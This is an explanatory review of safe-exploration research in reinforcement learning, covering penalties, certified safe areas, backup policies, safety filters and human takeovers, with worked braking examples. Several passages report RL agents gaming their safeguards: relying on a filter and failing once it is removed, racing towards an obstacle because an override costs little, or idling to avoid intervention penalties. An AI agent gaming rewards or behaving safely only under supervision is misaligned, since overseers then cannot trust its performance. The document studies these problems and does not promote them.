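The car starts with a low speed limit, and the algorithm raises it as long as doing so improves the worst-case return. The networks' predictions tend to differ for speeds the car has not tried, which keeps the limit from rising until the car has enough experience near it. Stachowicz and Levine also train the networks to make less certain predictions for actions beyond the limit.

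A low starting speed matters more for a cautious agent because it is easier to deter from driving. In the trip example, an agent that averages the worst 10% of outcomes prefers driving only if q is below 0.1/(1 + C). With a penalty C of 10, that threshold is 0.9%, the same as for an ordinary agent with a penalty of 109. Stachowicz and Levine's simulated cars had less incentive to stay idle, since a rollover ended the episode with a reward of zero. But in their tests of a simulated running robot, another method that also optimised worst-case returns produced a robot that barely moved, at 0.03 metres per second, compared with 9.61 for RACER.

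On the real course, they compared RACER with an earlier system based on soft actor-critic.

| Result | Earlier system | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 m/s | 2 | 0 |
| Final lap time | 5.9 s | 5.2 s |
| Final average speed | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |

RACER's car was 14% faster and had two failures instead of four, neither at high speed. But the paper does not state how many training runs it used, and with only six failures in total, two equally safe methods would differ by at least this much 69% of the time.

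The simulations are stronger evidence. Each agent trained for 250,000 steps in five runs, on flat and on bumpy ground.

| Agent | Rollovers, flat | Final speed, flat | Rollovers, bumpy | Final speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 287 | 5.9 m/s | 363 | 4.2 m/s |
| Soft actor-critic with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.9 m/s | 315 | 4.2 m/s |
| RACER | 69 | 6.8 m/s | 100 | 4.6 m/s |
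| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.9 m/s | 152 | 4.7 m/s |
| RACER without its treatment of uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 m/s | 165 | 4.6 m/s |

An automatically adjusted penalty prevented few rollovers. Adding the rising speed limit to the rest of RACER prevented about a third of the remaining rollovers, mostly early in training, and had little effect on the final speed. Most of the improvement over soft actor-critic therefore came from the cautious critic.

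Too much caution also hurt performance, which dropped sharply when the agent considered only the worst 5% of outcomes or fewer. The method needs some actions that the designer knows to be safe, such as driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine did not aim to eliminate failures, and they note that a full-scale self-driving car would need a true safety constraint.

### What easy practice can fail to teach

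Some skills learned when the stakes are low have to change when the stakes are higher. The car in the earlier braking example needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only 2.5 metres to stop from 5. Suppose an agent has learned at low speed to brake 3 metres before an obstacle. If it did the same at 20 metres per second, it would hit the obstacle at more than 19. Raising the speed limit in small steps makes such errors smaller, because each new speed is close to one the agent has already practised.

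An agent can also learn to rely on a safeguard. Suppose a risky route earns 1 point but needs a rescue on 10% of trips, and a rescued agent earns nothing. The risky route is worth 0.9 points on average, so the agent learns to prefer it to a safe route worth 0.8. Without the safeguard, those 10% of trips would each incur the penalty C, and with C = 10 the risky route would be worth −0.1.

Turchetta and colleagues address this by limiting how often a student may trigger a safeguard. They prove that if the rescues and failures allowed in training add up to no more than the failures allowed afterwards, any policy that meets the training limits will also meet the later limit without the safeguard. This holds because removing the safeguard can turn an episode with a rescue into at most one failure. A designer who tolerates one failure per 100 episodes would therefore allow at most one rescue per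 100. The guarantee applies only to students that meet the training limits, and some may not meet them by the end of training.

RACER's simulated cars rolled over less and ended up faster than those trained with soft actor-critic, so having fewer crashes to learn from did not seem to hurt them. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that with fewer failures in the data, the networks could estimate ordinary returns more accurately. Their cars still had some failures, so the result does not show what happens to an agent that has never crashed. A designer can give an agent experience of crashing by letting it crash at full speed in a simulator before it drives a real car slowly.

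## Can an agent explore only where it is known to be safe?

Stachowicz and Levine's cautious cars rolled over far less often than ordinary ones, but they still rolled over dozens of times in simulation. Other researchers aim for no failures. Their agents take an action only if existing knowledge implies that it is safe, and they use what they observe to identify more safe actions.

### When no learner can choose safely

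Suppose a robot has to cross a ravine by one of two bridges that look identical, and one of them will collapse. If the robot picks the left bridge with probability p, it falls with probability p when the left bridge is the weak one, and with probability 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these numbers is 50% or more, so in the worse case no rule for choosing beats a coin toss. A larger penalty for falling doesn't help the robot tell which bridge is safe, and if it refuses to cross, it never learns to do its job.

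To do better, the robot needs information from elsewhere. Its designer might give it a map that marks the weak bridge. If bridges sag before they fail, the robot can put one wheel on the planks and see how far they sag. It might also ask somebody who has crossed the bridge.

Much of learning theory assumes that no mistake is irreparable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most algorithms that learn while acting try essentially every behaviour to see what works. This makes sense only under that assumption.

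Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, do not make that assumption. They consider an agent that is guaranteed to become optimal eventually in any environment a computer program could describe. They prove that if no plan in its actual environment brings almost the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 something will either destroy the agent or incapacitate it, meaning that it can no longer bring about its own destruction. They consider incapacitation a serious loss because an agent in the real world that could not harm itself would be able to do very little.

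The proof relies on such an agent having to keep retrying every plan, because it can never rule out that a plan it has neglected would now work better. If one plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent on each try, the agent's chance of surviving 500 tries of that plan is below 0.7%.

The guarantee of eventual optimality is also a poor safety goal. It only requires the agent to do as well as it can from its current state, so a wrecked robot that can get no more reward counts as optimal.

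The theorem applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance. The designer of a self-driving car can rule out many of them, and Cohen and colleagues say that self-driving crashes might cease to be a difficulty in practice as AI advances.

### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its actions for a while. That probability falls towards zero as Mentee runs out of things to learn. The researchers prove that Mentee's performance at least matches the mentor's in the long run. In a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent, Mentee did better than its weak mentor and better than agents designed to become optimal everywhere.

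Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, who has to know which bridge will hold. Mentee also isn't guaranteed to find a better route than the mentor's.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* likewise argues that high-stakes applications need a designated supervisor the agent can ask for help. This suits decisions the agent can anticipate. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer.

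### Growing a safe area from a safe start

An agent without a mentor can start in a small area that its designers know is safe and extend that area step by step. Suppose a rover drives along a straight track and must stay off slopes steeper than 30°. Its designers know that the slope changes by at most 4° per metre, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. One measurement of the slope may be wrong by up to 2°, but repeated measurements reduce the error to 0.5°.

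| Rover's position | Measured slope | Steepest possible slope 1 m ahead | What the rover can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 18° ± 2° | 24° | 1 m and 2 m |
| 2 m | 21° ± 2° | 27° | 3 m |
| 3 m | 25° ± 2° | 31° | Nothing new |
| 3 m, measured repeatedly | 25° ± 0.5° | 29.5° | 4 m |
| 4 m, measured repeatedly | 28° ± 0.5° | 32.5° | Nothing new |

At the start, the slope is at most 20°, so it can be at most 28° two metres ahead, and the rover can certify both of the next positions. At 3 metres, one measurement isn't precise enough, but repeated measurements are. At 4 metres, even with a perfect measurement, the slope at the next position could be 32°, so the rover stops. The slope at 5 metres might really be 27°, and the ground beyond it flat.

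The designers' assumption about the terrain matters as much as the measurements. If they had assumed that the slope changes by at most 2° per metre, they would have certified the track as far as 5 metres from the first measurement alone. If the true slope was 18° at the start and steepened by 4° per metre, the certified track would have included ground at 38°.

A safe position is also of little use if the rover can't leave it. Suppose the rover can drive down a ledge between 2 and 3 metres but not back up. The slope at 3 metres is acceptable, but if the rover can't certify any position beyond it, it is stuck there. The rover should therefore enter a new position only if it can return to its earlier safe area through positions it has certified. Moldovan and Abbeel studied this requirement in 2012, and Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause combined it with gradually expanding a safe area in 2016.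 The requirement also keeps the rover inside the viability kernel, since there is always a way back to safe ground.

### Less computing, more measurements

Most algorithms of this kind estimate safety with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values at unvisited places and gives a margin of error for each. The time to update it grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take eight times as long.

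*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, divides the terrain into cells and keeps running totals for each one. A new measurement changes only the totals of nearby cells, so an update takes the same time however much data the agent has collected.

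The agent looks for certified cells from which it could step into a cell that might be safe but isn't yet certified. Among these, it goes to the one whose safety estimate is most uncertain, travelling only through certified cells. When the remaining uncertainty is small enough, it stops expanding the certified area and looks for the most rewarding policy inside it.

The margin of error for each cell has two parts:

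margin = L × λ + a noise term that shrinks with more measurements

L is the Lipschitz constant and λ is the distance within which measurements count as nearby. With the researchers' settings for a 400-cell grid, the margin is 0.33 after one nearby measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because a neighbouring cell's true safety may differ.

They also tested the algorithm on a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain recorded from orbit. Slopes above 29° counted as unsafe, and the rewards were random. They compared the algorithm with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes.

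| Result | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, after exploration | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |

The figure of 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The paper does not explain this, so its claim that the new method finds nearly three times as much safe ground is doubtful. SNO-MDP also ran with a rule that stops expanding the certified area once the best policy appears to lie inside it, so some of the difference would be deliberate.

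The saving in computing time is more convincing. On a separate 20-by-20 grid, CoLSAFE-MDP's computing time stayed almost flat between 50 and 300 iterations, while the older method's rose steeply. Neither method had a violation there, and their rewards were similar.

However, Murali and colleagues note that their method expands the safe area more cautiously and needs more iterations. The faster calculation justifies this for a rover with a weak processor. A car can carry a fast computer, and each extra measurement takes time on the road, so the slower calculation may suit it better.

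The caution also limits the final policy. Even with unlimited measurements, a Martian cell needs an estimated slope below about 25° to be classed as safe from its own data, although the safety limit is 29°. The algorithm is guaranteed to come close to the best policy within the safe area, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the permitted gap is at least 16 points, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would be worth 100.

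### How far can the safe area grow?

CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and has to learn only which places are safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies an agent that is also unsure where its actions lead. For each action in each state, the agent has a set of possible next states, and it may take the action only if it could continue safely from all of them.

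Their method alternates between finding the largest zone in which the agent can stay safe whatever the true outcomes are, and exploring that whole zone. The agent uses data from the zone and the Lipschitz constant to rule out some outcomes of actions outside it, so more actions qualify as safe and the zone grows. The process ends when data from inside the zone can no longer rule out any outcomes that matter.

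Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks during exploration, and that it can grow only if data from inside it provide information about actions outside. The robot at the ravine therefore can't enlarge its zone by studying the ground on its own side, unless something connects that ground to the strength of the bridges.

The method was tested in three small simulations, and the final zone was compared with the largest one that an agent with perfect knowledge could use. The agent broke no safety limits in any simulation.

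| Simulated system | Rounds until the zone stopped growing | Share of the true safe zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Cart that speeds up and slows down along a line | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Vehicle steering around an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

The pendulum result might reflect a real limit on safe exploration, or it might come from a shortcut in the algorithm. Finding every outcome that could be ruled out would take too much computation, so the algorithm removes only some of them.

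Small changes in the assumptions greatly affected how much of the zone the agent found. The cart's true Lipschitz constant is 1.73. The agent found the whole zone when the assumed constant was 1.90, but only 1% of it when the constant was 2.00. The agent also started with exact knowledge of the cart's behaviour in a small region around its resting point. Halving the radius of that region, from 2 to 1, reduced the share of the zone it found from 100% to 0.4%.

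An agent that explores only 1% of the safe zone stops there because it lacks proof that going further is safe, so reducing the crash penalty would not make it explore more. It records zero violations, the same as an agent that explored the whole zone, so a violation count means little without a measure of how much the agent explored.

Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a Lipschitz constant that is too high and lowering it until the agent can explore a reasonable area, without going below the true value. But the designer doesn't know the true value, and the area keeps growing even after the constant falls below it and becomes unsafe. Statistical methods can estimate the constant from recorded data, but the data may not include the sharpest change.

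The method also works only on small grids. Its computing time can grow with the cube of the number of state-action pairs. The researchers propose using neural networks to avoid this but have not tested them.

### Planning for every plausible model

For larger problems, an agent can learn a model of how the machine moves and track how uncertain that model is. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its data fit any braking rate between 4 and 6 metres per second squared. A plan based on the average rate, 5, lets the car start braking 40 metres away, which is too late if the true rate is 4. A safe plan has to assume the lowest rate and start braking 50 metres away. Once gentle braking has shown that the rate is at least 4.8, the car can wait until it is 42 metres away.

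A complex machine has too many plausible models to check them all. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a limited number of models at random and accept a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every one. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real machine, the policy also meets the original limit on that machine.

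This can require many samples. If each sample has a 1% chance of being close enough, the agent needs about 300 to be 95% sure that at least one is. With 30 samples, the chance is only 26%. The researchers used 30 samples in their small simulations and five neural networks in their larger ones, and found that in practice they needed far fewer samples than the theory requires.

Their agent must also choose policies that visit sufficiently uncertain situations. If the most rewarding safe policy already does so, this requirement doesn't affect the choice. Once no safe policy can meet the requirement, little is left to learn within the safe set, and exploration ends.

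In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, the agent stayed within its safety limit in every episode over five runs and came close to the best possible reward. An agent that used only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

The planner in these tests still used a penalty, subtracting points whenever a plan exceeded the limit in one of the 30 models. The agent incurred this penalty in imagined trips, so it could learn from it without having an accident.

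### Keeping a cautious policy in reserve

An agent can explore more freely if it always has a safe policy to return to. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a policy that is safe but performs poorly, which designers can train in a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, checks each action before the agent takes it:

cost so far + worst plausible future cost if the cautious policy takes over after this action < limit

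If the action fails the test, the cautious policy takes control. Suppose the limit is 10 and the agent has already used up 4. It may take an action after which the cautious policy would add at most 5, but not one after which it might add 7. (The algorithm also discounts later costs.)

The agent practises in a learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. If the cautious policy would earn 3 points and the agent can safely earn 5, it learns to stay in control. If it can't, it loses nothing by handing over. This avoids the usual problem of choosing how severely to penalise the end of an episode. In two tasks, agents trained without these endings kept relying on the cautious policy and incurred higher costs.

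Experiments on five simulated tasks compared SOOPER with three other methods. SAILR also hands control to a backup policy, while CRPO and an ordinary Lagrangian method try to meet the limit but don't guarantee it during training. All four started from the same cautious policy, which had been trained on a machine with somewhat different physical properties. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks and performed about as well as, or better than, any other method that did so.

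The cautious policy helped with learning as well as safety. In one test, where the goal was half the usual size, SOOPER started from a policy trained on the larger goal and learned quickly. An agent whose only emergency response was to brake also stayed within the limit, but learned more slowly. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch failed to do so in 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on.

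Vignola and colleagues later compared their neural-network version with SOOPER on five simulated tasks. Both started from the same recorded data, and each had 25 training runs per task. Vignola's agent stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than the safe methods it was compared with. However, their proof covers only the version that uses Gaussian processes.

### A real car among tyres

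Both groups tested their methods on the same kind of small remote-controlled race car, which had to drive to a goal behind three tyres. Its controller chose an action 60 times per second. Delays in the motors and the position measurements made the car hard to control.

Wendl and colleagues began with a policy trained in a simulator and let the car continue learning on the real track. Over five runs, it ended with about twice the reward of the original policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. They repeated the experiment with a starting policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

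Vignola and colleagues also began with recorded driving, using 25,000 steps collected with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit, whereas a version that relied on the average of its cost estimates had higher costs.

These results show that a real machine can improve through its own practice without serious accidents, which few of the simulated studies of penalties could show. The car could still hit the tyres while staying within the limit, because the cost measured the energy lost in collisions and Vignola and colleagues set the limit to allow minor contact. The two studies share several authors at ETH Zurich, so they do not independently confirm each other. In both, the car already had a working policy when it began practising.

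### Good policies beyond the safe area

A cautious agent may never find the best policy, even if that policy is safe. Suppose a tree has fallen across the middle of a wide road. A car can pass on either side, but the right is faster. If the car has learned to pass on the left and changes its steering a little at a time, it must try a path that hits the tree before it can learn to pass on the right.

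Vignola and colleagues account for this in their theorem, which guarantees nearly the best performance only among policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones. Passing on the right isn't one of those policies. The agent might still discover it if all its sampled models predicted that it was safe, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. A designer can help by giving the agent several starting policies, including one that passes on the right.

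Caution also lowers performance within the safe area. In one simulated task, Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER performed better with less pessimism but was more reliably safe with more. Using more neural networks in Vignola and colleagues' method likewise widened the safety margin and slightly lowered the reward. These losses were modest, but Yang and colleagues' cart lost almost all of its performance.

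### How well the assumptions fit traffic

The guarantees hold with a probability that the designer chooses, and raising it close to 1 widens the noise term only modestly. For CoLSAFE-MDP's 400-cell grid, reducing the permitted chance of error from one in 20 to one in a million widens the term by about 40% after ten nearby measurements. But this probability accounts only for unlucky measurements and is valid only if the method's assumptions are true. In traffic, several of them often are not.

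Safety can change abruptly, for example when the road one metre ahead is icy or a child steps out from behind a van. A Lipschitz constant large enough to allow for such changes would leave almost nowhere for the agent to explore. CoLSAFE-MDP also assumes that a place stays as safe as it was when the agent measured it, but a junction that was clear a minute ago may now be full of cars.

A car may have no safe state to return to. Stopping is safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway, and the car can't reverse to its last known safe position. SOOPER needs only a safe policy instead of a safe state, but a designer who had a policy that was safe in traffic under every plausible model would already have most of what they wanted.

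Other drivers are harder still to model. The proofs for SOOPER and for the sampling method assume that whatever the model can't predict is random noise, independent from one moment to the next. A driver who brakes because the car has just cut in violates that assumption. SOOPER stayed within its limits when researchers added a different kind of noise to its actions, but none of these studies included other road users.

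Both methods limit only the average cost of a trip, so an occasional terrible accident is still possible. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. name stricter limits on individual states as future work, along with learning without a reset after each episode.

The assumptions fit a car's own handling much better. On a closed track, a designer could let a car learn how it brakes on worn tyres or how fast it can take a bend, since stopping there is safe and the car's response usually changes gradually with speed. The track would have to be free of ice, and a person would still have to return the car to the start after each attempt.

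## What does an agent learn when something steps in before a crash?

An agent with a good enough safeguard can try any action, because the safeguard stops the dangerous ones. A safety filter may replace a single action, a backup policy may take over for a while, or a person may take the controls. Because the crash never happens, the agent never receives the penalty for it. The designer has to decide what feedback to give the agent instead, and the wrong choice can teach it to rely on the safeguard.

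### Filters and backup policies

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a filter before training starts. The designer writes the safety rules in a formal logic and supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond. An algorithm then treats the task as a game against the environment and finds the irrecoverable states, where the worst responses would make a violation unavoidable. The filter blocks any action that could lead to one of these states.

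Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, learn the filter from data. A neural network estimates how strongly an action changes a measured quantity over one time step:

next value ≈ current value + g × action

If the predicted value exceeds its limit, the filter makes the smallest correction to the action that keeps the value within the limit. Suppose a car is moving at 12.5 metres per second under a limit of 13, and full throttle would add 2 in the next second. Half throttle would take the car to 13.5, so the filter reduces it to quarter throttle.

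Dalal and colleagues first trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and they report no violations while the agent learned afterward. But the random episodes ran without the filter and ended whenever they broke a limit, so the reported total excludes any violations in those episodes.

This filter also looks only one step ahead. A car at 20 metres per second that makes ten decisions per second covers 2 metres per step. A filter that checked only for a collision in the next step would react about 2 metres from a stopped lorry, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. Dalal and colleagues add a small margin to allow for inertia, but in this case the margin would have to be 40 metres.

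Other methods hand over control until the danger has passed. *Recovery RL* (2020) first uses recorded data to learn where violations tend to happen. One policy then pursues only the task, and a separate recovery policy steers to safety when a violation looks likely. The method's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of earlier methods in six simulated tasks, and 3 times on a real robot avoiding obstacles.

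*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) presents SAILR, a method that steps in only if the agent's action is riskier than the backup policy's by more than a set amount. If the agent's action has a 31% risk of failure and the backup's has 30%, taking over would achieve little, so SAILR leaves the agent in control. A rule that stepped in whenever the risk exceeded 10% would take over.

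### What to tell the agent about an override

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stopped lorry 40 metres away, the shortest distance in which full braking can stop the car. The trip is worth 1 point if the agent brakes, but the car crashes if it drives on. With a filter that replaces "drive on" with full braking, the trip is worth 1 point whichever action the agent chooses.

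| What the agent learns from after an override | Value of braking | Value of driving on | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action it proposed | 1 | 1 | Either, since the filter will brake |
| The action the filter took | 1 | No new evidence | Depends on its old estimate |
| The action it proposed, with a penalty of 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Brake |
| The action it proposed, with −1 and the end of the episode | 1 | −1 | Brake |

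If the agent learns only from its proposed action, it has no incentive to brake, because the filter prevents the crash. It may drive safely while the filter is active and crash without it.

Recording the filter's action gives the agent another example of successful braking but no evidence about driving on. If the estimate for driving on starts at 0, the agent learns to brake. If a neural network has set that estimate at 2, perhaps because driving on is usually rewarded on an open road, the agent keeps proposing to drive on. Acting on an overestimate normally corrects it, but here the filter prevents the crash that would lower the estimate.

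Any penalty for overrides, however small, makes braking the better choice at this point. A larger penalty also encourages the agent to keep a margin. Suppose the agent mistimes last-moment braking on 10% of trips and needs an override. Slowing down earlier avoids overrides but takes longer, so the trip is worth only 0.9. Slowing down earlier is then better if the penalty is above 1.

But a novice may need an override on half its trips. If the penalty is above 2, its average score falls below zero. Staying parked then scores better, so the agent becomes timid without ever crashing. An overcautious filter can have the same effect on a skilled driver. If it steps in three times on an ordinary trip, even a penalty of 0.5 each time makes driving worse than staying parked.

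SAILR ends the agent's episode at an override and subtracts 1 point, while the backup policy brings the machine to safety. In the trip example, this works like a crash penalty of 1, so driving is better than waiting once the agent avoids an override on more than half its trips. Wagener and colleagues prove that the size of any penalty above zero does not affect whether the best policy avoids overrides. Their proof assumes that ordinary rewards are never negative and that the agent always has an action that won't trigger an override.

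If each step loses points, as it did for Hao's robot arm, the agent can instead learn to end the episode early to avoid losing more. Ending the episode also limits what the agent can practise. If a car needs an override at the lorry on every trip, it never learns to drive the road beyond it.

### Does the filter's action count as the agent's own?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* argues that value estimates should use the action the machine carried out. Otherwise, the estimate for "drive on" reflects a safe stop that the brakes produced. The opposing argument is that the safety filter is part of the agent's environment, so if driving on always leads to automatic braking, a safe stop is the result of choosing to drive on.

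In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested both options on a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite random disturbances. They also tested a fixed penalty for overrides, and a combination in which the agent learned from both the penalised proposal and the executed action. They used five learning algorithms, with ten runs of each.

Penalizing the proposed action gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides, whether the filter substituted a random safe action or the safe action closest to the agent's. Learning from the executed action helped when the replacement was the closest safe action but reduced performance when it was random.

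Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement is often an action the agent would hardly ever choose. This is a problem for algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation, which assume the data come from the agent's current policy. They therefore recommend using the penalty where possible and recording the executed action only with algorithms that can learn from another policy's behaviour. Their tasks were simple, and they warn that other tasks may need a more carefully chosen penalty.

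An agent that also learns a model of the machine can use both the executed action and the proposed one. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the executed action for the model, which has to predict what the brakes do. It stores the proposed action for the policy and subtracts the distance between the two actions from the reward as a penalty. The agent therefore loses little reward for a small correction and much more for proposing to accelerate when the filter applies full braking.

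A penalty of this kind can also train the filter. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter trained with penalties for safety violations and for changing the requested action. The filter may let dangerous actions through if the penalty for changes is too large, while a penalty that is too small provides little incentive to leave safe actions unchanged.

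### Taking the filter away

Alshiekh and colleagues see no need to change the reward, because their filter stays in place after training. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds and compared results with and without a filter. Following the path exactly would take the drone slightly outside the permitted area.

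The filter used a model to predict 20 steps ahead and accepted an action only if the drone could still reach a known safe region. The agent learned from its proposed action, with a penalty equal to a chosen weight times the square of the filter's correction. Every episode began in a state that the filter could keep safe. The table shows averages over five training runs per setting. The maximum possible return is 250.

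| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, 0.1 points per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

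The agent with a penalty weight of 1 had the highest return with the filter but could hardly fly the course without it. At a weight of 10, the average return was the same with and without the filter but varied much more without it. Once the filter was removed, every kind of agent broke limits, even when its return was good, though larger weights reduced the number of violations.

At a weight of 100, the return with the filter was about 5% below the best. This may be mild timidity, but the difference is smaller than the variation between tests.

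The penalty was useful even with the filter in place. An agent trained without a filter or penalty kept pushing against the limits when the filter was on, which made the drone's controls jerk back and forth. A measure of this jerking fell from 16.4 for that agent to 7.5 with a penalty weight of 1 and 3.0 with a weight of 100.

Agents without a filter failed to learn when the penalty for breaking a limit was above 1 point, whereas filtered agents still learned at a correction weight of 100. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a small correction loses few points even at a high weight. Still, the result fits the idea that a penalty interferes less with learning when it depends on the size of the mistake. Filtered agents also reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps, although each step took about five times as long to compute.

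Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained agents in a simulator and flew each one five times on a real drone with the filter on. The agent trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 scored 316 out of 375, while one trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264. But an agent trained with no filter and an ordinary penalty of 1 point per violation scored 312. On the real drone, then, training with the filter improved the return only slightly more than a simple penalty did.

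Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR so that the agent could eventually do without its backup. In their simulations, the agent broke far fewer limits during training than agents trained with methods that constrain average cost. In one version, for a simulated running robot, the backup stepped in based on the predicted height of part of the robot's body after its next action. The robot had no violations during training, but after training it was consistently unsafe without the backup. A version that planned several steps ahead produced robots that were safe without the backup.

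Wagener and colleagues think the simple rule probably stepped in when every available action would trigger an override. In the braking example, if the filter reacts only 2 metres from the lorry, the agent can no longer avoid an override at that point. If it has already earned 5 points for speed and the override takes away 1, it still gains 4 points, so it learns to race towards the lorry. The number of crashes in training stays at zero, so it doesn't reveal the problem.

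### When a person takes the controls

A person can recognise dangers that nobody has written into a model. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a person watched an agent learn Atari video games for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A second program was then trained to imitate the person's decisions and take over. When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, this method prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An agent trained without blocking kept causing catastrophes because it forgot what it had learned about the danger.

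Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would need too much human labour in more complex settings. If the imitator needs 1,000 examples of blocked actions and a person blocks one action every ten minutes, that person has to watch for about 167 hours, or longer if the agent makes fewer mistakes as it learns.

When a person takes over from an agent, the timing can be more informative than the person's action. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies the driver learns to brake at the last second. The paper's method instead gives the agent a reward of −1 for the action that led to the takeover and 0 for everything else, so the agent learns to avoid situations where a person would step in.

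The first tests of Luo's method used simulated experts. One expert for a walking robot scored only about 20 on a scale where 100 is a good performance. Agents trained with Luo's method, which learns from the timing of interventions, scored 103, while agents that copied the expert's corrections scored between 12 and 20. When the expert intervened at random times, the score of Luo's method fell to 19. The expert walked poorly but judged the robot's actions well, and in further tests the agents did worse when its judgment was less accurate.

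In a simulation of a robotic hand turning a pen, interventions became less frequent as the agent improved. With a person supervising a real robot arm, the agent learned to fit a peg into a tight hole with 100% success after six rounds of practice, which took about 20 minutes including resets. It learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. The person could step in several times per attempt, so the number of rounds is not the number of interventions.

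An agent can also exploit this reward scheme by doing nothing, which scores 0, the highest possible score, unless the supervisor steps in when it is idle. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and they tended to step in when progress stalled. The researchers had asked them to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may not apply to a safety driver who watches only for danger.

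Taking over when an agent makes slow progress can keep it from idling, but can also make it harder for the agent to learn what is safe. If a human supervisor takes over both when a car hesitates at a junction and when it pulls out too soon, the same penalty follows two opposite mistakes, and the agent needs enough examples of each to tell them apart. The supervisor's actions are also not always good examples. In *Q-OIL*, they were better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

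*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) separates the warning from the correction. A person presses a foot pedal to take over a robot arm and hand, and the system labels each moment by whether the person has taken over. A learned model predicts when a person would take over, and the agent treats a high prediction as a risk to avoid, so it can receive a warning before anyone touches the pedal. When a person does take over, the robot hand starts from its current position and does not jump to match the person's hand.

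### Late reactions and unseen dangers

A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres in the 1.5 seconds a supervisor takes to react. If the car then needs 40 metres to stop, the supervisor must decide to brake at least 70 metres from the lorry. An agent that would have started braking at 50 metres would have stopped safely, but the supervisor cannot wait to find out. If each takeover brings a penalty, the agent learns to brake early enough to reassure the supervisor, which may be much earlier than safety requires.

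Watching for rare mistakes is also tiring. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, delay and cost as limits on how long people can supervise training. If takeovers become less frequent, the agent may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. Independent tests of the agent can show which. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a learned agent to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a person as a last resort. This reduces the supervisor's work but depends on another learned judgment of danger.

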